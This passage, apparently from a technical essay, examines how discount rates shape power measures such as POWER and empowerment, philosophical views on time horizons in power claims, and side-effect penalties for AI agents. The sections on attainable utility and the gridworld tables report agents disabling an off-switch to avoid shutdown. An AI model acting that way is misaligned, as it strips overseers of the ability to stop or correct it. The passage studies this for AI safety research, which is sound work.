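For one person, with the experiment's settings, a moment when the person has W bits of power scores −2^(−ηW). The measure adds up these scores, discounted at γ_r. The score rises toward a ceiling of zero as W grows, so each extra bit adds less than the one before.

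In a version of the running example, one person can always choose between two outcomes, while another has no choice at first but can choose among three outcomes at every later moment. The second person has more long-term power when γ_r is above (1 − 2^(−η))/(1 − 3^(−η)). This threshold is 0.761 at η = 1.1, the value that Heitzig and Potham use, and 0.844 at η = 2. As η approaches 0, it approaches 0.631, the threshold for discounted empowerment, because people are then ranked simply by a discounted sum of bits.

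Because the score has a maximum, no amount of later power can make up for a long enough delay, as with POWER. At γ_r = 0.99 and η = 1.1, a person who has no choice for 63 moments or more ranks below a person who always has two options, even if the first person later gains unlimited power.

In a follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive from eight axioms how to add up power over time. For example, putting the same opening before two courses of events must not change which one ranks higher, and moving power to an earlier moment must raise the total. The axioms lead to exponential discounting but allow any γ_r between 0 and 1. Heitzig and Potham treat both discount rates as normative parameters, meaning that someone has to choose them based on values.

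In their example, γ_h affects how many times a robot asks a person to confirm an order. The person orders one of two irreversible actions but makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. Asking again catches mistakes but takes another step, which reduces the value of reaching the goal. Under their formula, a robot that gives no weight to the person's later power carries out the order at once if γ_h = 0.9, asks for one confirmation if γ_h = 0.99 and asks for two if γ_h = 0.999.

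Heitzig and Potham also tested the 2025 measure in a small gridworld, where a locked door kept a person from reaching a goal that the robot did not know. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. They set both discount rates to 0.99 in every run to encourage farsighted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would still help at lower rates.

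### The maximum occupancy principle

According to the *maximum occupancy principle*, agents act to keep their future paths as varied as possible. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) measure this variety by adding up the uncertainty in the agent's choices at every future step, discounted at γ. The formula can also include the uncertainty about which state comes next, but they leave this out of their simulations.

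Without that term, the two-option state scores 1 bit at every discount rate and the waiting state scores γ · log₂ 3, so the two scores are again equal at γ = 0.631. An agent in the return state can choose among three states on every other step forever, and the principle counts each new choice. At γ = 0.99 the return state therefore scores about 80 bits, compared with 1 for the two-option state, while POWER and discounted empowerment both rank the return state lower.

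The discount rate doesn't matter if all the uncertainty comes at the first step. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), the agent chooses once between an action with a fixed result and an action that leads to one of two states at random, and nothing more can happen after that. The score counts both the choice and the random result, and its maximum is log₂ 3 bits at every γ. The agent reaches this maximum by taking the random action two-thirds of the time, although it can't control where that action leads.

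Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the principle with empowerment on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The agent lost energy at each step and could no longer move if it ran out. Agents that followed the principle moved back and forth between the two corners, while those that followed empowerment mostly stayed near one. The principle uses an infinite discounted sum and empowerment uses a fixed number of steps, but the two measures also count different things, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from how they treat time.

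## Should a claim about power name its time horizon?

People often compare power without giving a time horizon, as in "the minister has more power than the mayor". Such comparisons may be incomplete. Empowerment requires a number of steps and POWER requires a discount rate, and for some pairs of states, which one scores higher depends on the number of steps or the rate chosen.

There are at least four views about how to handle time in claims about power. The first is that a speaker should always state the time horizon. The second is to use the discount rate of the person in question, and the third is to take "more powerful" to refer to the long run. The fourth is to call someone more powerful only if they rank higher at every horizon.

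### Three pairs of people

Three examples help test these views. Each compares two people. One can choose immediately between two settled ways of life, and so is in the two-option state, with 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon and a POWER of ⅔ at every discount rate. The other person's options change over time.

- A prisoner has twelve months left to serve, with no choices to make, and can then settle into any of four ways of life. He is compared with a free man who has few prospects.
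- A student has three years of study ahead and can then enter any of six careers. She is compared with a wage earner who can choose between two jobs now.
- A ruler can choose among ten courses of action in each of the next three months. He then loses office and spends the rest of his life in exile. He is compared with an ordinary citizen.

With uniform random rewards, the prisoner's POWER is ½ + 0.3γ¹², the student's is ½ + (5/14)γ³ and the ruler's is 10/11 − (9/22)γ³. Each time step is one month for the prisoner and the ruler and one year for the student.

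| Pair | Ahead at short horizons | Ahead at long horizons | Empowerment changes order at | Crossing point for POWER | Effective horizon at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner and free man | Free man | Prisoner | n = 13 months | 0.952 | 21 months |
| Student and wage earner | Wage earner | Student | n = 4 years | 0.776 | 4.5 years |
| Ruler and citizen | Ruler | Citizen | n = 4 months | 0.840 | 6 months |

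These figures assume that a month in prison is worth as much as an average month elsewhere. If it is worth nothing, regardless of the prisoner's goal, the crossing point rises to 0.985, an effective horizon of about 66 months.

The models also treat the future as fixed. But a ruler who spends what would have been his last three months in office arresting the plotters may keep his position, and using power can increase or reduce it. Two people may disagree about how powerful the ruler is because they expect different things to happen to him, and choosing a horizon would not resolve that.

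### Always naming a time

The case for always naming a time starts from two premises.

1. Power is the power to do something.
2. Doing something takes time, and a person who can do more than someone else by one date may be able to do less by another.

The conclusion is that "more powerful" is incomplete until the speaker says by when.

Many philosophers would accept the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes abilities as a kind of power, and Turner and colleagues base POWER on the "dispositional" view, in which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Someone who thinks of power as something people simply have, like height, would reject the premise. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued against that picture for a different reason. He called it a recurrent flaw to treat power as an attribute of a person, since power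 is always over somebody.

The second premise raises the question of when a person has a power that they can use only later. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), someone can have power over an event long before it happens. David Braybrooke objected to the consequences, which Goldman describes in *Power, time, and cost* (1974). On Goldman's analysis, Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate Warren Burger as Chief Justice some thirty years later, and a twelve-year-old boy in 1974 might have had the power to hit the first home run of the 1990 baseball season. Braybrooke thought that Nixon and the boy might have been able to acquire these powers but did not yet have them.

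The same dispute arises over the prisoner, whose thirteen-step empowerment is 2 bits today because he could be in any of four places in thirteen months. Braybrooke might say that the prisoner doesn't have this power yet and will gain it on the day of his release. If that is right, empowerment at a long horizon measures a person's prospects of gaining power, and only empowerment at a short horizon measures the power they already have.

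This is hard to apply consistently, because most powers take several steps to use. A judge can free a defendant but has to hear the case first. If only the next step counted, an agent in a locked room would have more power than one in an endless corridor. It might be better to distinguish steps that a person can carry out alone from steps that depend on other people's choices. Nixon needed millions of voters to support him, while the prisoner only has to wait. Under that rule, the prisoner already has the power to settle in any of the four places a year from now, and it is natural to include the date when describing that power.

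The boy also has to learn to hit, but POWER leaves out learning because it assumes the best policy for each goal. Turner and colleagues point out an odd result of this assumption. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say a person therefore has the power to win it.

Turner and colleagues give an example with two states and an enormous number of possible actions. In the first state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the second, two outcomes each require one particular action, and every other action leads to a third outcome. The second state has more POWER at every discount rate (¾ against ⅔ with uniform rewards). An agent that starts out knowing nothing will soon learn to reach both outcomes in the first state, but it is extremely unlikely to find the two rare actions in the second. Turner and colleagues say that, in a sense, the first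 state gives this agent more power.

They then define a version of POWER that uses only the policies the agent knows. If the agent starts one step before these two states, its score at γ = 1 is ½ while it acts at random, ¾ once it has learned to reach three of the five final outcomes, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. So the comparison between the two states depends on how long the agent has had to learn, even though the discount rate doesn't change their order. This is another reason to ask "by when?" It also applies to the student, since part of what she gains in three years is knowledge.

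A comparison of power can depend on a time without naming one, because listeners can fill in what speakers leave out. "It is raining" doesn't mention a place, yet it is true or false only of some place. In the same way, someone who calls the ruler powerful on the day he signs a decree probably means this week, while a biographer may mean his whole life. So although people seem to understand ordinary comparisons that don't name a time, this doesn't show that the time is irrelevant.

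An unstated time horizon is harder to infer when the people talking have different periods in mind. Drezner (2021), in *Power and International Relations*, argues that this happens among scholars of world politics, who agree that power is their field's central concept but not on what it means. He suggests they disagree partly because most of them make hidden assumptions about time and rarely say what period their analyses cover. Claims about power can leave out other details too. Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, treats power as having several dimensions, so that it can rise on one while falling on another. A time horizon would be one more detail to specify, along with who the power is over and what it covers.

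The worked reversals support the second premise, because all three pairs change order as the horizon grows. They don't show that a speaker always has to name a time. Suppose a second prisoner has the same release date but can settle into only three ways of life. The first prisoner is never behind him and is ahead from month 13, so a speaker can call the first prisoner more powerful without naming a horizon. The reversals also have no bearing on the first premise, because someone who thinks power is like height could reply that empowerment and POWER measure something else.

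### Using the agent's own discount rate

The complaint by Turner and colleagues that empowerment's horizon is arbitrary suggests a way to avoid naming a time.

1. A measure of an agent's power should not depend on a number that an observer picks arbitrarily.
2. An agent's discount rate already determines how much each future step matters to it.

A claim about the agent's power should therefore use the agent's own discount rate, and the speaker need not name a horizon.

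Turner and colleagues do not go quite this far. Their definitions treat the discount rate as a variable separate from the description of the world, so each POWER score is already calculated for a particular discount rate. Their remark about empowerment shows that its horizon, n, is not the agent's own. It does not show that the agent's own horizon is the right one for comparing power.

The main objection is that patience is a preference, and a change in what people want should not change what they are able to do. Suppose two students each have three years of study ahead, followed by a choice of the same six careers. One has a discount factor of 0.9 a year and the other 0.6, which gives them POWER of 0.760 and 0.577. The patient student therefore has more power than the wage earner, at 0.667, and the impatient student has less, although both students can enter the same careers at the same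 time.

The ruler has more POWER when he is less patient. His POWER is 0.558 at a monthly discount rate of 0.95, which is lower than the citizen's, but 0.858 at a rate of 0.5, which is higher. He could overtake the citizen just by ceasing to care what happens to him after the third month, even though his options in office and in exile would be the same.

Political theorists have had a similar argument about preferences and luck. The essay *power and luck* (2012), on the political theorist Steven Lukes's website, discusses Keith Dowding's definition of power. Dowding looks at the chance that a person would get what they want if they acted, across possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in certain preferences. This separates power from the luck of wanting what suits others. The essay's example of such luck is the Taliban, whose interests were for a time close to those of the United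 States. Brian Barry disagreed with Dowding and treated power as the ability to change outcomes. Barry's account gives no reason to count patience as power either, because a more patient student can bring about the same outcomes as a less patient one.

POWER sets aside the agent's particular goal but keeps its patience, and removing every preference except patience needs a justification. A defender could reply that a person who cares nothing for next year has no use for next year's options, so those options add nothing to their power. This would be a good reply if POWER measured how well someone is placed to get what they actually want, but it doesn't.

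One justification for using the agent's own discount rate is that Turner and colleagues want to predict what agents will do. An agent with a discount rate of 0.6 chooses its actions using that rate, so POWER at 0.6 is the relevant score for predicting whether it will tend to seek POWER. The agent's own rate may therefore be suitable for prediction but not for comparing what two people can do.

Comparing two people is also difficult when their discount rates differ. If the student's score uses her rate and the wage earner's uses his, the scores may differ because of their situations or because of their patience. An observer could use one rate for both, but would have to choose and state it, which amounts to naming a time horizon.

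Treating γ as the chance of surviving each step makes it a fact about the world instead of a preference, but POWER still doesn't reflect how long someone can expect to live, because it is rescaled to an average reward per step. For example, if one person in the two-option state has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each month and another has a 99 per cent chance, both have a POWER of ⅔. Their average optimal values differ, at about 1.2 and 66.5.

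For the ruler, this reading would give a misleading score. Suppose that instead of leaving office on a fixed date, he has a one-in-four chance of losing it each month. If his discount rate represents that risk, his POWER is 10/11, or about 0.91, because the score covers only the months in which he still rules. If the model instead includes exile as a state he may enter, and he discounts at 0.99, his POWER is about 0.51. Using γ for risk is therefore appropriate only if nothing of interest happens after the process "ends".

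The reversals support the complaint that the ranking can depend on a number the observer has picked. They also count against the remedy, because at each crossing point a small change in someone's patience would change who counts as more powerful. They don't settle whether preferences may contribute to power at all, which is the question that divides the two sides.

### The long run

We could also take "more powerful" to mean more powerful in the long run unless the speaker says otherwise.

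1. An advantage that disappears with enough time is only a head start, while power concerns what a person can achieve in the end.
2. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every state approaches a limit, and no one has to choose a number to find it.

So a claim about power made without a time horizon should be about that limit. The prisoner's long-run POWER is 0.80 and the student's is 0.86, both higher than the 0.67 of the people they are compared with. The ruler's is 0.50, the lowest possible score.

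The long run is a strange standard for judging people's power. It gives the ruler the same score as someone who has never had a choice, even if he can start a war this afternoon. It also gives the same score to someone who has options now and someone who will get them later. Suppose one person can enter the six careers after three years and another only after thirty. In the long run both score 0.86, but at a yearly discount rate of 0.95 they score 0.81 and 0.58.

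A worse problem is that people die. If the model includes death as a state that everyone eventually enters and nobody leaves, everyone's long-run POWER is the average reward of that state, ½. The prisoner, the free man and the ruler then tie with each other and with the dead. This is less of a problem for a company or a country, which may have no fixed end.

In the long run, at γ = 1, delay also doesn't matter, so staying put, where possible, is always at least as POWER-seeking as moving. Turner notes that the agent therefore cannot expect any action to increase its POWER. Its POWER may still rise by luck, as when a prisoner wins a risky appeal, but its POWER before the appeal already included that chance.

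Suppose a school-leaver has a place on the student's course and can put it off for another year as often as she likes. In the long run, she could settle into any of the six careers or put off the course for ever. That gives her seven options, so her long-run POWER is 7/8, or 0.875. If she enrols, she can no longer put off the course, and her POWER falls to 6/7, or 0.857. Until then it stays at 0.875, even if she waits forty years.

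Yet a very patient school-leaver would enrol at once for six goals out of seven, because putting off the course for ever is the best of the seven lives for only one goal in seven. Turner and colleagues give a similar case with three final states. One action leads to a state with a long-run POWER of ¾ and another to a state with ⅔, but the second action is best for two-thirds of goals.

At γ = 1, studying doesn't increase anyone's power. A student's score is 0.857 at both the start and the end of the course. At γ = 0.9, it is 0.760 with three years left, 0.789 with two, 0.821 with one and 0.857 on graduation. Most people would say that a person has more power after finishing a degree than just before starting it, and any γ below 1 gives that result. The long-run standard gives an odder result over a whole life. Choices can only close off possible lives, so apart from luck, a newborn baby should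 have at least as much power as the adult it will become.

With uniform rewards in a finite world, there is a discount rate above which the order of two states stops changing. A defender could use this threshold instead of the limit, and call a state "more powerful" if it is ahead at every rate above it. Finishing a degree would then have value again, and a person three years from six careers would rank above a person thirty years from them.

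But the threshold may be far beyond any horizon that matters to a human being. If the prisoner had sixty years left to serve instead of one, he would leave prison in his nineties. He would still count as more powerful than the free man at any discount rate above 0.9992 a month, where the effective horizon is about 102 years, because he would still have four ways of life to look forward to.

The reversals show that states can rank differently at the two ends of the scale, which is a reason to say which end one means. They don't support the premise that only the end state counts. Someone could argue equally well for the next step, since POWER also has a limit as γ approaches 0. The school-leaver's case is evidence against the premise, because the time she spends waiting is a real loss to her.

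### Agreement at every horizon

The most cautious view allows a comparison without a time only if the time makes no difference.

1. A speaker who gives no horizon should be right whichever horizon the listener has in mind.
2. Some pairs of people keep the same order at every horizon, and others do not.

On this view, "A is more powerful than B" is true only if A scores at least as high as B at every horizon and higher at some. If their ranking reverses as the horizon changes, neither is more powerful.

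Many everyday comparisons pass this test. Suppose the student can leave her course whenever she likes and take either of the wage earner's two jobs. Every future open to the wage earner is then open to her just as soon, and she also has six careers ahead of her if she stays. She can do at least as well as the wage earner whatever her goal and however patient she is. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards that are drawn independently from the same distribution. If one state's possible futures include a copy of another's, with different states in the same pattern, the first state has at least as much POWER at every discount rate.

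In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state that leads only back. Its current state has the same POWER as the hall between the kitchen and the study. If the agent could also stay in the neighbouring state, the POWER of its current state would be ⅔, which is higher than the hall's at every discount rate between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of ½, so all three keep the same order at every such rate, and a speaker can rank them without mentioning time.

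The objection is that people seldom argue about pairs like these. They argue about the prisoner, the student without a way out and the ruler. The rule doesn't settle those cases, so it may not be much use in the disputes people have.

Its defenders can reply that giving no ranking is correct. If the free man can do more this year and the prisoner can do more afterwards, a single ranking would hide one of those facts. Someone who needs a ranking can take a weighted sum of power at each horizon, but changing the weights can also reverse the order.

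When neither of two states counts as more powerful, they are not necessarily equally powerful. Neither of the two prisoners with the same release date can be ranked against the free man, because each is less powerful than him for twelve months and more powerful afterwards. If that made each prisoner equal to the free man, the prisoners would also be equal to each other. But the prisoner with four ways of life ahead of him is more powerful than the one with three.

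Anyone who applies the rule also has to say whether "every horizon" means every number of steps, every discount rate or both. An order can hold throughout for one measure and reverse for the other, as it did with the three separate corridors and the one-pause state. Requiring both leaves more cases in which the rule doesn't rank the states.

The reversals establish the second premise, since there are pairs of each kind. But the pairs were chosen to illustrate a point, so they do not show how common each kind is among real people. That would take realistic models of people's lives. The reversals also cannot settle the first premise, which is about what speakers mean. A speaker who leaves out the time may have a particular horizon in mind and expect the listener to know it, as with the decree and the biography.

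A weaker version of the rule requires agreement only over a limited range of horizons. The prisoner has more empowerment than the free man at every horizon of thirteen months or more, so the claim "from the month after his release, he will be able to do more" is true and leaves nothing out, but it still names a time.

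## What the discount rate does to a side-effect penalty

A side effect is an unwanted change that an agent causes while doing its task. If designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it has no reason to walk around a vase in its way. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything that might go wrong. Some researchers therefore subtract a general penalty from the reward, which is larger the more an action changes what the agent could do afterwards. Like POWER, this penalty requires a discount rate, and the rate affects which actions are penalized most.

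### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli propose a penalty called attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They expect designers to get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. The correction helps only if the agent can still do what the new reward calls for, and a factory robot can't do that if it has broken expensive equipment.

Nobody knows the corrected reward in advance, so the method uses *auxiliary goals*, which are reward functions that serve only to measure how an action changes what the agent could achieve. In the experiments they are random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each state. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the discounted reward that the agent would collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

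PENALTY(s,a) = the sum over all auxiliary goals of |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

SCALE(s) = the sum over all auxiliary goals of Qᵢ(s,∅)

and the agent's reward for the action is

R(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for the task. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the λ of discounted empowerment.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 6 if it does nothing and 7, 8 and 9 if it pushes a crate. The changes are −3, 0 and +3, so PENALTY is 6. SCALE is 24, so the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE is 0.25. At λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, pushing the crate reduces the robot's reward by about 0.17, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

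The penalty counts gains as much as losses because an agent can gain by avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing leads to the agent being switched off, disabling the off-switch raises the value it can attain for nearly every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize that action.

SCALE also keeps the penalty comparable across discount rates. An agent that permanently loses one of two stay states loses 1.5 in average optimal value at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99, because later steps count for more at the higher rate. Without SCALE, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would make the penalty for the same loss eleven times as large. Average optimal value before the loss is 6.5 at γ = 0.9 and 66.5 at γ = 0.99, so the loss is 0.23 of that value in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

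In most of the test levels, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so PENALTY equals SCALE, their ratio is 1, and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, whatever γ is.

### Relative reachability

*Relative reachability* measures how much harder an action makes it to get to other states. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

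R(x;y) = the maximum over policies of the average of γᵣ^N

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γᵣ as the discount rate, reachability shrinks with distance in the same way as a delayed reward loses weight, and it is 0 if the agent can never get to y.

Setting γᵣ to 1 gives the undiscounted form, which is the highest probability of ever reaching y. In a deterministic world, this probability is 1 if y can be reached and 0 if it can't. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the discounted form approaches this value as γᵣ approaches 1.

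The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a *baseline* state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = the average over all states y of max(R(b;y) − R(s;y), 0)

The agent's reward falls by β times this penalty, where β sets the penalty's strength. The formula replaces any gain in reachability with zero, so only losses count. Krakovna and colleagues also test a version that counts both gains and losses.

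Suppose a state is three steps away from the baseline and thirteen steps away after the agent's action. At γᵣ = 0.99, its reachability falls from 0.970 to 0.878, which adds 0.093 to the sum used to compute the average. At γᵣ = 1, the extra distance adds nothing. If the action makes the state permanently unreachable, it adds 0.970 at γᵣ = 0.99 and 1 at γᵣ = 1.

The rate γᵣ is separate from the γ with which the agent discounts its task reward, so a designer can give a short-sighted agent a far-sighted penalty. Relative reachability also works at γᵣ = 1, because reachability never exceeds 1. Attainable utility sums rewards over an infinite horizon, and Krakovna and colleagues left its undiscounted version out of their experiments because of convergence problems.

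### Detours and permanent losses

A bound on the penalty for reversible actions shows how γ affects both penalties. A goal's *rescaled value* is its optimal value after applying POWER's rescaling, which turns it into an average reward per step.

Suppose the agent can get from state s to state s′ in d steps and back in d steps, and all rewards are between 0 and 1. An agent at s can always walk to s′ and then do what it would have done from there. It collects at least zero on the way, and everything afterwards has γ^d times the weight. The rescaled value at s is therefore at least γ^d times the rescaled value at s′, and the same holds in the other direction. Since no rescaled value is above 1, the two differ by at most

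1 − γ^d

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves the equivalent limit for unscaled values. The limit holds for every goal, including the one the designers intend. If an agent can always return to its starting state within d steps, its designers can therefore lose no more than this limit, although in many worlds agents cannot avoid making some irreversible changes.

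If two states are ten steps apart in each direction, moving between them changes the average rescaled value by at most 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 0.10 at γ = 0.99. Permanently going from two stay states to one lowers that average from ⅔ to ½, a drop of 0.17, at every γ.

1 − γ^d is only an upper limit, so it does not give the loss from a detour for typical goals. Suppose that doing nothing leaves a robot in a hall, from which it must enter one of ten rooms and stay there. One action sends it down a passage that returns to the hall after ten forced steps. Another permanently locks five of the rooms. With uniform random rewards, the detour lowers the average rescaled value by (1 − γ¹⁰) · (10/11 − ½), and locking the rooms lowers it by 10/11 − 5/6.

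| γ | Ten-step detour, limit for any goal | Ten-step detour, average goal | Five of ten rooms locked for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.409 | 0.076 |
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.266 | 0.076 |
| 0.97 | 0.263 | 0.107 | 0.076 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| 0.996 | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.076 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

Locking half the rooms permanently and being away for ten steps incur the same penalty at γ = 0.980. At γ = 0.9, a robot minimizing its penalty would lock the rooms rather than be away for ten steps. At γ = 0.996, it would take a detour of up to 51 steps to keep the rooms open.

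Relative reachability behaves the same way. If a detour puts 100 equally distant places ten steps further away, the penalty at γᵣ = 0.9 is the same as for permanently losing about 65 of them. At γᵣ = 0.99 it is the same as for losing nine or ten, and at γᵣ = 1 there is no penalty.

A low γᵣ also makes the penalty for distant losses small. At γᵣ = 0.9, permanently losing access to a place 50 steps away adds 0.005 to the sum, while moving a place from one step away to eleven adds 0.59, over a hundred times as much. At γᵣ = 0.99, the loss adds 0.61 and the delay adds 0.09.

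These examples favour a γ near 1 if the aim is to prevent permanent damage. But some temporary changes matter too. A robot that blocks a corridor for ten steps and then moves aside changes the rescaled value of any goal by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.999, even if somebody urgently needed to get through. With an undiscounted penalty, the robot could block the corridor for a thousand steps without being penalised, as long as it could still move away.

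### A penalty of zero at the crossing point

Attainable utility preservation takes the absolute value of the change for each goal before summing over goals, so gains on some goals can't cancel losses on others. Suppose that doing nothing leads to the two-option state and an action leads to the waiting state. At γ = ⅔, the crossing point, both states have the same average optimal value, so a penalty on the change in that average is zero, even though the agent has permanently lost two stay states and gained access to three others.

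At the crossing point, the action raises the rescaled value of 47 per cent of random goals and lowers that of the other 53 per cent. The gains and losses cancel, but the effect on individual goals is large. The average absolute change is 0.23, more than the 0.17 for a permanent drop from two stay states to one.

| γ | Change in the average over goals | Average of the absolute changes |
|---|---|---|
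| 0.1 | −0.142 | 0.309 |
| 0.5 | −0.042 | 0.242 |
| ⅔ | 0 | 0.231 |
| 0.9 | +0.058 | 0.238 |
| 0.99 | +0.081 | 0.249 |

A penalty on the average would also be small at rates near the crossing point. The average of the absolute changes is zero only if the action changes no goal's value. Counting only the losses, goal by goal, also gives a nonzero penalty at the crossing point, about 0.115.

Whether the zero is a mistake depends on the purpose of the penalty. A designer who has no idea which goal will turn out to be right, and who cares only about the expected result, should be indifferent between the two states at γ = ⅔. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) makes this precise with a model in which an agent does not know its true goal and learns it with probability p at each step. Until then, its best policy maximises a reward that combines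 the average reward of the present state with the average optimal value, summed over time at a discount rate of (1−p)γ. In one equivalent form, the penalty is p/(1−p) times the fall in average optimal value compared with doing nothing, with no absolute value taken.

The theory therefore supports the penalty that is zero at the crossing point, but it assumes that the agent learns the whole of the true goal and pursues it perfectly, and that the designers have the right probabilities for the possible goals. The action would hurt a designer with a particular unstated goal, say one that needs a room in the two-option state. Taking absolute values protects such a designer but also discourages changes that are harmless or useful. According to the 2022 paper, the choice between the two penalties, and the choice of baseline, is still "more of an art than a science".

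The model also has two discount rates that other work tends to merge. The agent should plan with (1−p)γ until it knows its goal, and γ is its discount rate after that. If designers expect to correct the agent after ten steps on average, p is 0.1. With γ = 0.996, the agent should plan at a rate of about 0.896, an effective horizon of roughly ten steps, but value its future options at 0.996, an effective horizon of 250 steps. The penalty can therefore use a high γ even when designers expect to correct the agent soon.

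Turner and his co-authors also tried a version of attainable utility preservation without the absolute value. In two small levels, it produced the same behaviour as the original. With the signs as printed, this version lowers the agent's reward when its average optimal value rises and raises the reward when that value falls, so one would not expect it to protect the agent's options. Tests on two levels at a single discount rate, 0.996, are not enough to show that the absolute value makes no difference.

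### Tests of different discount rates, 2018 to 2020

The early experiments used gridworlds, small worlds of square cells in which each level tests for one kind of side effect. *Conservative Agency* used five levels with episodes of at most 20 steps, a reward of 1 for the task and a hidden score of −2 for the side effect. Its default γ was 0.996. The table gives the outcomes at this γ for an agent with no penalty, two versions of attainable utility preservation, and relative reachability. The simple version compares each action with one step of doing nothing, while the planning version looks nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level.

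| Level | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Simple version | Planning version | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing up and down | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
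| Interference | Stopping a pallet that would reach a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues varied γ for the simple version and found that the best rate in Options was about 0.996. At low rates, they report a substantial penalty for mere movement, since the value of an auxiliary goal then depends mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. This agrees with the 1 − γ^d limit. A step that the agent can undo in one move changes a rescaled value by up to 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.004 at γ = 0.996. Before division by SCALE, the penalty for ten such steps could reach 1 at the lower rate, which is the whole reward for the task, but no more than 0.04 at the higher one.

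Performance in Options fell again as γ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the agent needing more experience to estimate the auxiliary values when more future steps count. It trained for 6,000 episodes. The best γ in this test therefore depends on how fast the algorithm learned as well as on which side effects matter, and an agent that could compute the values exactly might do as well or better at a higher γ.

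The simple version failed Correction because its comparison stops after one step and so misses delayed effects. After waiting one step, the agent still has time to disable the switch, and changing γ does not fix this.

Krakovna and colleagues compared γᵣ = 0.99 with γᵣ = 1. They used four levels, 10,000 training episodes and 20 random seeds, and chose the best of eight penalty strengths for each combination. Their scores run from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the ideal one. They also varied the baseline, which was either the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, or the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. The table gives the scores for relative reachability, counting only losses, with the baseline of never having acted.

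| Level | Behaviour wanted | γᵣ = 0.99 | γᵣ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Reach the goal and leave a customer's sushi on the conveyor belt | Near-ideal | Near-ideal |
| Vase | Take a vase off the belt and leave it off | Score of 0: puts it back | Leaves it off |
| Box | Push a box aside, not into a corner | Near-ideal | Near-ideal |
| Survival | Leave the off-switch alone | Disables it | Disables it |

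In Sushi, an agent without a penalty already scored 0.8. Discounting made little difference to any of the penalties, and the baseline mattered more. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because once the customer has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state where the sushi exists.

In Vase, the result depended on the discount rate. The baseline contains a broken vase, because the vase would have broken at the end of the belt if the agent had never acted. An agent that has rescued the vase can still reach the states with a broken one, but it has to put the vase back on the belt first. At γᵣ = 0.99, this delay produces a small penalty on every remaining step of the episode. Returning the vase to the belt ends the penalty, and the agent loses nothing by doing so because it has already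 collected its reward of 50 and the level doesn't penalize movement. At γᵣ = 1, the delay produces no penalty, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. Any positive penalty is enough reason, so an agent that learned perfectly would also put the vase back at a slightly higher rate below 1.

Penalizing gains as well as losses brings the fault back even at γᵣ = 1, because rescuing the vase lets the agent reach states that are no longer reachable in the baseline. Comparing each action with skipping only that action removes the fault at both rates, because the agent is then penalized for the rescue once instead of at every later step. The relative reachability agent that failed Offset in *Conservative Agency* used a γ of 0.996 and the baseline of never having acted. Turner and colleagues note that the undiscounted form passes.

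In Box, relative reachability and attainable utility did well with every baseline. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, scored 0 with or without discounting. Pushing the box aside is irreversible in a minor sense, because the agent can push it back but ends up on its other side. The older measure gives every irreversible change the maximum penalty, so it penalizes this harmless push as much as wedging the box into the corner, and raising γᵣ does not help.

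The result in Survival also did not depend on the discount rate. When the baseline was never having acted, the agent disabled the switch only under penalties that counted losses but not gains, since staying on does not reduce what it can reach. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that undiscounted relative reachability works with a baseline of never having acted, but that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes too should compare each action with skipping it. But the two discount rates they use are close together. At γᵣ = 0.99, a delay of 20 steps, the length of a whole episode in Vase, reduces reachability by at most 0.18. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a small penalty for reversible changes does harm, but it is a poor guide to what happens at γᵣ = 0.9, where detours can add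 more to the penalty than permanent losses do.

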